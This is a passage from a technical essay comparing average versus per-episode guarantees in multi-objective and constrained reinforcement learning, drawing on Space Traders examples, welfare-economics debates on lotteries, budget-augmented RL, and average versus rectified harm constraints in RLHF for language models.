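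| Task | Environment | Random policy | Best policy for infinitely many episodes | Single-episode planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even exploration | Small example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Even exploration | FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Even exploration | Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Even exploration | Mountain Car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation | Small example | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
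| Imitation | FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation | Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation | Mountain Car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Largest of three costs | Small example | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

The planner had the lowest cost in eight of the nine settings and tied for lowest in the ninth. The last row is closest to the three-action example, because minimising the largest of several costs is like maximising the smallest of several returns. In that row, the planner's cost was about 9 per cent lower than the cost of the policy for infinitely many episodes.

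The planner is the only policy that optimises the right criterion and the only one with memory, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefits of the two. The planner needs a simulator of the environment, and its record becomes impractically large when there are many states and actions.

An average over single episodes can still hide a few very bad ones. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, replace the average cost with the entropic risk measure,

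(1/β)·ln E[exp(βz)],

where z is the cost of one episode. When β is close to zero, this is almost the average, and as β grows it moves towards the worst case. For a policy that costs 1 in a tenth of episodes and nothing in the rest, it is 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.71 at β = 8.

In one experiment, an agent in a grid has to fetch two resources while avoiding enemies. At β = 0.125 and β = 1 the average costs were 0.16 and 0.18, but enemies defeated the agent in a small fraction of runs, at a cost of 1. At β = 8 the agent was never defeated, but in 82 per cent of runs it came home with nothing or with only the second, less valuable resource, and the median cost was about 0.87.

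## When a guarantee on the average is good enough

In Space Traders, the 80/20 mixture of TI (teleport out, safe route home) and II (safe route both ways) guarantees an 88 per cent success rate on average. A company that sends 100 ships can expect about 88 payments and 1,120 units of travel time. Sending every ship by II would bring in all 100 payments but take 2,200 units. That is 90 more units of travel time for each of the 12 extra payments, so a company that values a payment at less than 90 units is better off with the mixture.

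The company can reason this way because it bears the result of every trip, so a quick trip on Monday makes up for a lost ship on Tuesday. It cares only about the total, and the average is the total divided by the number of trips. Vamplew and colleagues call the per-episode criterion, ESR, clearly inappropriate for this problem. A ship either gets home or doesn't, so an agent that applies the 88 per cent floor to each episode can accept only certain success and must choose II. They judge II far worse for the user than DI, the best deterministic policy.

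### Two employers

Hayes and colleagues contrast a commuter whose employer lets early days make up for late ones with a commuter who pays a fine for each late arrival. In a similar example from Rădulescu and colleagues, a taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, and a train costs 5 and takes 30.

Suppose work starts 25 units of time after the commuter leaves home, and the flexible employer requires only that the average journey take no longer than 25. The commuter can then take the taxi one day in four and the train on the other days, at an average cost of 8.75 a day. The commuter arrives late three days in four, but neither side loses anything. If the employer instead fines each late arrival, mixing the train and the taxi is never better than the best single choice. With a fine of 10, the average daily cost is 15 for the train every day, 20 for the taxi every day, and 16.25 for the taxi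 one day in four. With a fine of 20, these costs are 25, 20 and 23.75.

But fines also add up over time. The yearly bill depends only on how many days the commuter is late, so a guarantee on the average number of late days protects this commuter completely. A guarantee on the average journey time does not, because one very early arrival can offset several late ones. The designer therefore has to average the right quantity. Averages fail more fundamentally when the harm does not add up, for instance if the employer dismisses anyone who is late three times.

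The number of days matters too. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a commuter with a monthly budget who has to be on time at least 75 per cent of the time, and classify this as a case for SER. In a month of 20 working days, the commuter can meet the target exactly by taking the taxi on 15 fixed days, for 325 instead of 400. A commuter who chooses at random each morning, with a 75 per cent chance of taking the taxi, meets the target on average but misses it in about 38 per cent of months.

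### One patient, one treatment

A patient is the standard example of someone who has only one episode. Roijers and colleagues see no reason to exclude stochastic policies in most applications, but they say that such policies can be undesirable or even unethical, and that a coin toss may be an inappropriate way to choose a patient's treatment. Hayes and colleagues expect patients would object.

In the three-action example, let the first objective be relief from the illness and the second be freedom from side effects. A strong drug returns (30,0), a mild one (0,30) and a third (10,10). A hospital that tosses a coin for each patient to choose between the first two drugs can report an average of (15,15), although no patient had that result. If each patient's utility is the smaller of the two numbers, every patient gets 0, whereas the third drug would have given each of them 10.

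The problem is averaging over patients who cannot share their results, rather than using a coin to assign treatments. A hospital that gave the strong drug to patients with odd record numbers and the mild one to the rest would get the same average and leave patients just as unhappy, without any randomness. Under ESR, randomising never beats the best deterministic policy, so a designer who picks that criterion for patients does not need to randomise.

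Choosing a treatment at random is also harmless to the patient when doctors have no reason to think that either treatment would suit this patient better. Clinical trials rely on this when they randomly assign patients to treatments. In the example, however, the hospital withholds a better treatment from the patient for the sake of its average.

### Losses that nobody can make good

Hayes and colleagues argue that, for a reservoir above a town, nobody should consider a stochastic policy that might open the dam gates and drain the reservoir, even if its other outcomes are optimal. For a known nonlinear utility, they recommend a deterministic policy that may condition on more than the current state.

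One reply is that a correct average would already rule this policy out. Suppose the policy drains the reservoir once in 1,000 episodes and causes 10,000 units of damage each time. The average damage is then 10 units per episode, which a user can weigh against the extra power. But if the designer only counts floods, draining the reservoir adds just 0.001 to the average number of floods per episode, the same as waterlogging a field equally often, and the policy looks fine.

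The theory of mixtures supports this reply. An optimal mixture can open the gates and destroy the town only if doing so is optimal for some weights on the objectives. Some deterministic policy that opens the gates then scores just as well under those weights. The weights or the measure of damage must therefore be wrong, and banning mixtures would not correct them.

This defence applies only to exactly optimal policies. An agent trained with an entropy bonus gives every available action some probability, including opening the gates. If that probability is one in a million, the average hardly changes, and the designer may never see the gates open in training.

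Choosing a reward for the catastrophe is also difficult. SER treats a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 as equal, so a user who thinks the second is worse has to build that judgement into the reward. For example, the reward could be minus the square of the excess water, so that one flood of size 100 counts for 10,000 and a hundred floods of size 1 count for 100 in total. The designer can also make the disaster a separate objective and cap its probability, but this is still a guarantee on the average. With a cap of one in 10,000 per year, a dam that runs at the limit has about a 1 per cent chance of draining over a century.

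The town's main complaint is that no later episode can compensate it for a flood, whereas the shipping company can send another ship. A deterministic policy doesn't necessarily protect the town either, since one that keeps the water high to generate power may flood it in a wet year. To protect the town, the designer has to remove the dangerous action or limit the loss in each episode.

### Behaviour that others have to plan around

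Vamplew and colleagues themselves object that the mixture of TI and II varies too widely. This matters most to people who have to plan around the outcome, such as a merchant who cannot tell whether a ship will take 10 units of time or 22.

The company can address much of this problem by publishing a rota. The average stays the same, and the merchant knows in advance which ships will be slow. If uncertainty still does some harm, the company can include that harm as another objective.

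Switching between policies may also have drawbacks that the usual calculation leaves out because it ignores what the agent did in the previous episode. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a government that changes course pays to wind down one production line and start another, retrains its personnel, and has unbalanced forces in the meantime.

In Space Traders, the 80/20 lottery changes policy between consecutive trips 32 per cent of the time. It saves 3.3 units per trip compared with DI, so the saving disappears if each change adds more than about 10.3 units. A rota of four TI trips and one II trip changes policy 40 per cent of the time and breaks even at 8.25 units per change. Running 80 trips of TI and then 20 of II needs only one change, but the company's expected success rate reaches 88 per cent only after all 100 trips.

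### After the draw

Before the draw, every crew has an 88 per cent chance of getting home. Afterwards, four crews in five will fly a policy that gives them an 85 per cent chance, and the fifth is certain to return. If the crews know the result, the 88 per cent guarantee no longer holds for any of them.

Suppose captains apply the company's rule again after the draw. A captain who has drawn TI rejects it because it falls short of the floor, and the best option is to draw again from the 80/20 mixture. A captain who has drawn II also wants to draw again, because II is safer than the rule requires and takes almost twice as long as the mixture. Since both would keep drawing, no ship would ever leave.

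In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) describe the same endless loop when a government tosses a coin to decide which of two people receives a good. They trace it to the assumption, called consequentialism in this literature, that the government would judge the problem after the toss as though the toss had never happened. They propose instead to judge each remaining option by its effect on the whole original plan, including the branch that the coin ruled out.

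In Space Traders, this changes the floor on the success rate after the draw. If the ship has drawn TI, its success rate s must satisfy 0.8s + 0.2 × 1 ≥ 0.88, which gives s ≥ 0.85. If it has drawn II, the condition is 0.2s + 0.8 × 0.85 ≥ 0.88, which gives s = 1. TI is the fastest policy that meets the first floor and II is the fastest that meets the second, so both captains follow the policy they drew.

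This rule is easy to defend for a fleet, because other ships actually carry out the other outcome of the draw. If the captains who drew TI switched to II and the others followed their draw, every ship would take 22 units and the company would lose the whole benefit of the mixture. The rule is harder to defend for a crew that flies only once, because the safe flight it might have drawn will never take place and its own chance is 85 per cent.

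The choice depends on the purpose of the floor. If the company wants 88 per cent of its cargo to arrive, the mixture is good enough. If 88 per cent is a safety standard to which each crew is entitled, every base policy has to meet it separately, which makes DI the best choice.

A deterministic policy can raise the same problem when the randomness comes from the environment. Vamplew and colleagues reproduce an example by Bryce and others (2007), in which a first action leads to one situation with probability 0.2 and to another with probability 0.8. The plan has to succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

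| Situation | Option | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (probability 0.2) | Careful | 100% | 50 |
| First (probability 0.2) | Cheap | 50% | 10 |
| Second (probability 0.8) | Careful | 75% | 30 |
| Second (probability 0.8) | Cheap | 0% | 0 |

The first action costs 1. Under SER, the best plan takes the cheap option in the first situation and the careful one in the second. It succeeds 70 per cent of the time and costs 27. An agent that wants to meet the floor in each situation must take the careful option in both, which raises the cost to 35. Anyone who follows the cheaper plan and lands in the first situation knows they have a 50 per cent chance of success, even though the agent did not choose its actions at random.

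### When the objectives are people

Hayes and colleagues object to treating one user's objectives as rival agents that vote or bargain, since the resulting compromise may not be what the user wants. But they accept modelling an altruistic agent that treats the welfare of each other person as an objective. One fairness test they describe compares Lorenz vectors, which are the running totals of a return's components sorted from smallest to largest. One return is fairer than another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's.

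Suppose the two objectives in the three-action example are two people. The Lorenz vector is (10,20) for "always a₃" and (15,30) for the average return of the even draw, so the draw is fairer on average. But each episode of the mixture returns (30,0) or (0,30), and both have the Lorenz vector (0,30). Neither (0,30) nor (10,20) dominates the other. If the same two people take part in a hundred episodes, each averages close to 15, but if each episode involves a new pair, half of all the people get nothing.

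Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether an equal chance is worth anything to the person who loses. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all follow the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. One of those axioms, independence, implies that if society is indifferent between two options, it can replace one with the other inside any lottery without making the lottery better or worse.

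The best-known objection comes from Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. As Epstein and Segal present it, a government has one indivisible good and two identical people, A and B. It can give the good to A, or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Since it cares equally about both, it is indifferent between A having the good and B having it. By independence, it is then also indifferent between the fair toss and a toss that gives A the good on both heads and tails. The fair toss is therefore no better than choosing A. Many people find this unacceptable, because only the fair toss gives B a fair chance.

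ESR also satisfies the independence axiom, even with a concave utility, because it scores each outcome and averages the scores. Giving the good to A, giving it to B, and flipping a coin between them all get the same score. SER with a concave utility matches Diamond's view, since it scores the average (½,½) above (1,0). For people who meet only once, the entire gain from a mixture policy therefore depends on rejecting the independence axiom for social choices.

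Epstein and Segal show what a society that agrees with Diamond is committed to. They keep the assumption that individuals follow expected utility, and require that society never object to a change that leaves nobody worse off. They also require a strict preference for the fair coin whenever society is indifferent between two options but some individuals disagree about them. Finally, if two options are equally good, a lottery that gives them chances of one third and two thirds must be as good as its mirror image. With a continuity condition, these assumptions imply a quadratic welfare function in which a blend of two equally good vectors is always better than either. Their symmetric example for two people is

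W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, with 0 ≤ λ < 1,

where u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities. As λ approaches 1, W approaches the square of the sum, which ranks options as Harsanyi does. At λ = 0.5, the even draw in the three-action example scores 675, always taking a₁ scores 450 and always taking a₃ scores 300. The draw is best for every permitted λ. But when λ is above 2/7, even giving everything to one person scores higher than (10,10), so a preference for fair lotteries can go along with a good deal of tolerance for unequal results.

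### Why the loser should accept the result

If the coin was worth tossing because B deserved a chance, B may ask for another toss after losing. Harsanyi's 1975 reply to Diamond included examples meant to show that such a preference for lotteries leads to absurd policies. Epstein and Segal answer that those examples tacitly assume consequentialism. Both people have an equal right to the good before the toss, but not after A has won.

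To illustrate the loss from starting afresh, they use an example in which two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either person, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Welfare is the product of the two expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then 5 + 2 = 7, and the product is 49.

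Suppose person 1 wins the health. Sharing the money equally gives utilities of (12,2), with a product of 24, while giving it all to person 2 gives (10,3), with a product of 30. A society that starts afresh after the toss would therefore give the winner's share of the money to the loser. But if it always did so, each person's expected utility before the toss would be (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5, less than the 7 under the original plan. Under Epstein and Segal's rule, society averages each result with the one it would have had if person 2 had won, (2,12). Sharing the money then gives (7,7), with a product of 49, while giving it all to person 2 gives (6,7.5), with a product of 45, so society keeps to the plan.

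Epstein and Segal credit Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) with defending the same rule for individuals who violate the independence axiom. Critics had claimed that such people would keep revising their plans in ways that let others exploit them. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's reply that this argument assumes consequentialism, which is essentially the independence axiom applied over time. Because these people already reject that axiom, the argument is circular.

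*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) asks whether a person values a lottery for itself or only for its outcomes. If the person values the lottery for itself, the paper argues, their later choices cannot be shown to be irrational in this way. With a mixture policy, someone who values a fair chance for itself has received it once the coin has landed, and has no reason to ask for another. The shipping company cares only about outcomes, but its other ships give it a reason to stick to the draw. A user who runs a single episode and cares only about its outcome has neither reason, and the draw had no point for that user.

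Harsanyi also asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If chance already decides who is born healthy or talented, another draw seems unnecessary. In one of his examples, a state uses genetic engineering to redistribute genes at random, and most people would not think this morally better than leaving them as they are. Epstein and Segal agree about the example, because under their rule the natural lottery counts the same as a coin toss, so society need not hold another draw.

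Epstein and Segal say that their model does not determine how far back to start or what weights people had at that point. Suppose two patients need one hospital bed. If illness and the journey to hospital are matters of luck, the order of arrival may already be a fair lottery. If one patient arrived second because she doesn't own a car, it is less clear that the lottery was fair, and the model cannot settle the question.

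Lotteries also have practical advantages that don't depend on these axioms. Epstein and Segal quote the judge in the trial of a sailor named Holmes, who had helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat in 1841. The judge thought the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because no other method guards against "partiality and oppression". A designer who picks the order of a schedule can likewise favour a friend. At γ = 0.9, alternating between a₁ and a₂ returns 15.79 to whoever goes first and 14.21 to the other person. Tossing a coin for the first turn gives both an expected return of 15, and their actual returns differ by only 1.58.

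### Claims of different strength

The philosopher John Broome defends lotteries by arguing that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims to a good in proportion to the strength of each claim. If the good cannot be divided, a chance of receiving it is a partial substitute. On his view, fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that people with equal claims "have been treated with perfect fairness" if they all get the same amount, however small.

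By this standard, "always a₃" treats two people with equal claims fairly in every episode, while a coin toss between a₁ and a₂ is only a substitute for fairness. The toss gives a larger total, 30 against 20, so the choice is between fairness and the overall good. A stricter critic would accept a lottery only when the outcomes are equally fair, and would always prefer a₃. The greedy schedule avoids the conflict by giving both people 15 every time, but it works only if the agent can divide the good over time.

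When one person's claim is twice as strong as the other's, on Broome's view they should have chances of two thirds and one third. Maximising the familiar SER utility 2 ln x₁ + ln x₂ gives the same result, since the best mixture takes a₁ with probability 2/3 and returns (20,10) on average. A linear utility with the same weights would always take a₁ and leave the second person with nothing.

Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects to Broome's view that fairness concerns only how well people's claims are satisfied relative to one another. Saunders argues that fairness itself requires claims to be satisfied, so leaving equal claims all unmet is not perfectly fair. On this view, a policy that returned (0,0) to two people who could have had (10,10) would be unfair to both of them as well as wasteful.

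### Questions that decide a case

Whether a guarantee on the average is good enough depends first on who bears the consequences of each episode. Hayes and colleagues imagine an agent that controls traffic and treats pollution across a city as a single objective. A map then shows high pollution around a school, so the designer splits the objective in two, one for the city and one for sensitive places. This works because the school is there in every episode and so has its own average. It would not help a patient who appears only once, because that patient has no average over future episodes.

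A guarantee on the average also depends on how many episodes there are before the average is judged, and that number may differ from the plan. Hayes and colleagues note that governments change and that their priorities for military spending change with them, so no plan is likely to stay optimal for fifteen years. If a plan spends ten years on one objective and the next ten making up for it, a new government may cancel the second half. Short cycles are safer because they stay close to the intended balance whenever they end.

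Even with many episodes, the designer has to check that a gain in one episode offsets a loss in another. Arriving early on one trip makes up for arriving late on another only if there is work to do in the extra time. Losing the cargo on 12 of 100 trips may be acceptable to its owner, but the crews on those 12 trips gain nothing from the other 88.

Finally, it matters who learns the result of the draw, and when. Epstein and Segal point out that a military draft lottery affects people before it takes place, because they must plan their lives without knowing the result, unless the state holds the lottery when they are born. A crew that learns its policy a month ahead can prepare for a trip of 10 units or of 22, but it also has time to refuse. A company that keeps the result secret until departure avoids refusals, but then four crews in five leave with an 85 per cent chance after accepting an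 88 per cent one.

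## Protecting the single episode and what it costs

In Space Traders, the two-leg delivery problem, trips take longer when the company wants a stricter guarantee of success. The 80/20 lottery over TI (teleport out, safe route home) and II (safe route both ways) has an average success rate of 0.88 and takes 11.2 units of time per trip on average. If every policy the company might draw has to reach 0.88 by itself, the fastest choice is DI (direct route out, safe route home), which takes 14.5. If every flight has to succeed, only II will do, and it takes 22.

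The gap between the first two prices changes with the floor. The table gives the shortest average time under each guarantee.

| Floor on success | Average over the draw meets the floor | Every drawable policy meets the floor | Every flight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 22 |
| 0.88 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 22 |
| 0.91 | 13.9 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 17.5 | 22 | 22 |

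A lottery can meet any floor on the success rate exactly, but the deterministic policies have only a few success rates. At a floor of 0.91, DI falls just short, so the company has to pay for II even though it needs only a little more safety.

These figures overstate the loss for a company that profits from the extra payments. Under DI, two more ships per hundred come home than under the lottery, and under II, twelve more do. If a payment is worth 50 units of time, the net loss per trip is 2.3 units for DI and 4.8 for II.

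### Screening the base policies

To protect each crew's chances, a designer can discard every deterministic policy that misses the floor and choose among the rest, which are the admissible policies. With the floor at 0.88, these are II, DI and ID. The company then has no reason to draw a policy at random, because no lottery over the three can have a shorter average time than the fastest of them. In general, when one objective has a floor and there is one other objective to maximise, a mixture can beat the best admissible policy only if it sometimes uses an inadmissible one. Drawing among admissible policies can still help if the user also wants a balance between further objectives.

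A search with linear weightings never finds DI, so a designer who runs one and then screens the results is left with II and loses 22 units. To find DI, the designer has to search directly for deterministic policies that meet the floor, which is easy with nine policies but NP-hard in general.

The rule also needs a definition of a single policy. An agent that teleports with probability 0.8 at planet A follows one stationary stochastic policy with a success rate of 0.88. This policy passes the screen, although its crews face the same odds as under the lottery. Screening therefore protects crews only if the admissible policies are deterministic.

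Finally, the designer has to know the success rates. DI's success rate is only 0.02 above the floor. After N test flights, the standard error of its measured success rate is 0.3/√N, so it takes 900 flights for that margin to equal two standard errors.

Even under DI, one flight in ten still fails, always on the way out.

### Replacing the lottery by a schedule

In the three-action example, protecting the single episode loses no utility when the discount factor is at least 1/2, because the greedy schedule achieves the lottery's average return in every episode.

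A less patient agent must give up some average return to protect the single episode. The most a deterministic sequence can guarantee both objectives is a fifth below the lottery's average at γ = 0.4 (2 against 2.5) and a third below it at γ = 0.3 (1.43 against 2.14).

In Space Traders, a schedule within a flight cannot replace the lottery. A rota across flights fixes the number of safe trips but does not make it more likely that all the ships return. With four TI trips and one II trip, the chance that all five ships return is 0.85⁴, or 52.2 per cent, compared with 0.88⁵, or 52.8 per cent, for five independent draws from the lottery.

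### Limiting the variation between episodes

Some users care about the average but can't cope with large swings. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a fishing company. Its cash flow depends on the average catch, but a very large catch causes storage problems and a very small one disappoints customers. They propose to maximise SER subject to a constraint on the variation between episodes, and describe it as a new aim for multi-objective reinforcement learning. They state the constraint only in words. One way to write it is

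maximise u(E[G]) subject to Var(Gᵢ) ≤ bᵢ for each objective i,

where the user chooses the limits bᵢ.

Their example is the standard version of the submarine problem, in which longer journeys lead to more valuable treasure. Alternating between a treasure worth 1 after one move and a treasure worth 124 after 19 moves gives an average of 62.5 in ten moves. A user who dislikes swings might prefer to alternate between 3 after five moves and 50 after 14, for an average of 26.5 in 9.5 moves. This average is much lower, but it is still higher than 16, the value of the best single treasure within ten moves.

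Space Traders has similar compromises. Each row of the next table meets the 0.88 floor on average. The policy IT takes the safe route out and teleports home.

| Policy or draw | Success rate | Average time | Standard deviation of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% TI, 20% II | 0.88 | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| 60% DI, 40% TI | 0.88 | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| 60% DI, 40% IT | 0.88 | 13.5 | 3.7 |
| Always DI | 0.90 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
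| Always II | 1 | 22 | 0 |

Choosing at random between DI and IT is faster than DI alone and varies less, even though TI dominates IT. IT reduces the variation because it always takes 12 units, whether or not the teleporter works. A designer who limits variation therefore can't start by discarding dominated policies, although this is safe when only expected returns matter.

Limiting the variance of each base policy is also not enough, because the random draw between them adds variance. The variance of time is at most 12.75 under each of TI and II, but 39.4 under the 80/20 draw. The policies that satisfy a limit on variance therefore do not form a convex set, and the linear program for average floors no longer applies directly.

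A limit on variation also doesn't ensure a good result, since a policy that fails every time has no variation in success. In the table, a lost ship lowers the recorded time, so DI takes either 16 units or 1, and most of its variation comes from the failures. The crew that draws IT has a predictable journey but only an 85 per cent chance of getting home.

### A deterministic policy with the best average

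Vamplew and colleagues also consider a simpler restriction, maximising SER over deterministic policies only. In their example, the agent first receives (1,0) or (3,0) with equal probability and then chooses among five actions, A to E. The user wants at least 4.4 on the first objective and as much as possible on the second. Three policies meet this minimum on average.

| Policy | Average return | First objective in one episode | Second objective in one episode |
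|---|---|---|---|
| Even draw between A and D | (4.4, 7.5) | Below 4.4 half the time | 5 or 10 |
| Always C | (4.5, 6) | 3.5 or 5.5 | 6 |
| E after a reward of 1, A after a reward of 3 | (4.6, 5) | Never below 4.4 | 0 or 10 |

Vamplew and colleagues recommend the second policy for its consistency, but it is consistent only on the second objective. On the first, it misses the floor as often as the lottery does. Only the third policy, which uses the accrued reward, meets the floor in every episode. Its average on the second objective is a third lower than the lottery's, and all of its variation between episodes is on that objective.

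To learn the second policy, their agent tracks the expected accrued reward instead of the actual one, the method that Ding and colleagues later tested in Space Traders. The expected accrued reward is always (2,0) when the agent reaches the choice, so it makes the same choice each time. In 19 of 20 runs it settled on C. In the other run, the first reward happened to average 1.891 during learning, which led the agent to settle on D.

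### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

A designer can also write the limit into the problem so that it holds in every episode. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) does this for costs that are never negative, such as damage, fuel or time in a dangerous area. The user sets a budget d for each episode's total cost. The method has three steps.

1. Add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at z₀ = d, and after a step with cost l it becomes z_{t+1} = (z_t − l)/γ, where γ is the discount factor for the safety cost.
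2. Change what the agent minimises. As long as z is at least zero, each step has its ordinary task cost. Once z is negative, each step costs a large number n.
3. Train any standard algorithm on the new problem.

With a budget of 10 and no discounting, costs of 3 and then 4 reduce the remaining budget z to 7 and then 3. Another cost of 4 would bring z to −1, and the agent would incur n at every later step. With γ = 0.9, z is 7/0.9 ≈ 7.78 after the first cost, because later costs count for less and the same budget covers more of them.

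The budget is a limit minus the reward accrued so far, so the Bellman equation holds again, as it does under ESR, and ordinary algorithms work. The agent can see how much budget is left, so it can take risks early and become careful when little remains.

If n were infinite, any policy with a finite expected cost would stay within the budget with probability one. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best such policy, assuming one exists, is also optimal for the original task under that budget. In practice n is finite, so the guarantee is approximate.

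The experiments used simulated pendulums, a robot arm and navigation tasks, with five training runs per method and, for most methods, 100 test episodes. On a pendulum with a budget of 30, three algorithms trained this way kept every test episode within the limit, while the methods that constrain the average let some episodes exceed it. On a double pendulum, the average-constrained methods learned policies that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. These policies met the limit on average, but the costs of single episodes varied widely even though the environment was deterministic.

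Both the penalty and the extra state variable matter. Without the variable, the double-pendulum agent had no information about its remaining budget, and it left part of that budget unused and did worse on the task. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and above produced new ones, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

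In the most complex navigation tasks, the agent still exceeded the limit in a few episodes, and in a few others it gave up the task to stay safe, which lowered average performance. The method does not prevent violations during training, and Sootla and colleagues did not test it with several limits at once. They accept that requiring the limit to hold with probability one is too strict for some applications.

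### What a budget can do for a ship and for a fleet

A budget works when losses build up gradually and the agent can react. In Space Traders, a lost ship uses up the whole budget in one step, before the agent can react. The only policy that stays within a limit below one loss in every episode is therefore II, which takes the full 22 units of time.

The result changes if the company treats 100 trips as one long episode with a limit of 12 losses. The agent can fly TI until it has lost 12 ships and take the safe route from then on. It never loses more than 12, and the average time is about 11.5 units per trip, only 0.3 more than under the lottery. Steering on the success rate so far takes longer, roughly 12 units, because it sends ships the slow way after early losses even when the fleet could lose more ships without exceeding the limit.

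This certainty applies to the company, not to each crew. On average, about 78 crews fly TI, each with an 85 per cent chance of getting home, and the rest take the safe route only because earlier crews were lost.

A total budget also requires that the episode ends or that costs are discounted. In an undiscounted process that runs forever, any policy with a steady cost per step eventually uses up a fixed budget, so the limit has to apply to the cost per step. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies state augmentation (adding variables to the state) to constrained problems of this type.

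### Average harm in language models

Developers of language models face the same choice between guarantees. They often train a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores its answers. The prompt is the starting state, each word or word fragment (token) is an action, and the episode ends when the answer is complete.

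*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and others, uses two scores. A reward model r measures how helpful an answer is, and a cost model c measures how harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the problem as

maximise E[r(x,y)] subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d,

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and d is a limit. During training, the primal-dual method adjusts a weight λ on the cost, as it does with the weight on success in Space Traders.

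The average covers both prompts and answers, so harmless answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, and any cost above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

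Compensation does not require a lottery over policies or any randomness in the model. It can occur even in a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because the prompts vary. Making the policy deterministic therefore would not help the person who receives the harmful answer.

Peng and colleagues also show compensation in training. They started from a model whose average cost was below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make the model safer, since the constraint was already satisfied.

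### A penalty for each harmful answer

To stop safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones, they replace each cost C with max(C, 0), which they call rectification. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 breaks the limit. Rectified costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if all of them are zero, except on events of probability zero. A limit of zero on the average rectified cost therefore applies to every answer.

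Their algorithm, RePO, divides each batch of answers into safe and unsafe ones. It trains on the safe answers only to make them more helpful. For unsafe answers, it maximises helpfulness minus λ times the cost. After each batch, λ changes by

λ ← min(λ + α · average of max(C, 0), λ_max),

where α is a step size. The penalty never falls, so a run of safe answers cannot earn the model permission to give a harmful one later.

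Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a 2024 method by Wachi and others that also constrains the average. They used two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. The table shows the average cost, the share of answers that the cost model rated safe, the share that GPT-4 rated safe, and the change in the helpfulness score.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Helpfulness |
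|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
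| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

A model can have a low average cost and still give many unsafe answers. The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost far below zero, yet 23 per cent of its answers are unsafe according to the same cost model. On Alpaca, Safe RLHF and RePO reach similar average costs, but 9.4 per cent of answers are unsafe with Safe RLHF and 3.9 per cent with RePO.

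The cost model's scores overstate the safety of all the trained models, because the experiment also used that cost model in training. GPT-4 rated 28 per cent of the answers from RePO's Alpaca model as unsafe, though it mostly judged answers to a different set of prompts.

Requiring every answer to be safe, rather than only the average, cannot raise the highest achievable helpfulness. Every model that is safe on each answer is also safe on average, so the most helpful model under the average limit is at least as helpful as the most helpful one under the stricter limit. RePO's advantage over Safe RLHF in the helpfulness column must therefore come from how well each method was able to optimise, and the experiment does not measure how much helpfulness the stricter guarantee itself sacrifices.

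RePO also falls short of its own guarantee. Because λ has a maximum, training can still reward a harmful answer if it is helpful enough. Language models normally give every token some probability, so even a well-trained model has a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The constraint also covers only the prompts in the training data and relies on the cost model to detect harm.

### Guarantees in later methods

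Several later methods strengthen Safe RLHF without protecting each answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and adds a test that bounds the probability of a violation. If the designer sets that bound at 5 per cent, at most one training run in twenty should produce a model whose average cost is too high. A model that passes can still offset harmful answers with safe ones, so the bound does not mean that 95 per cent of answers are safe.

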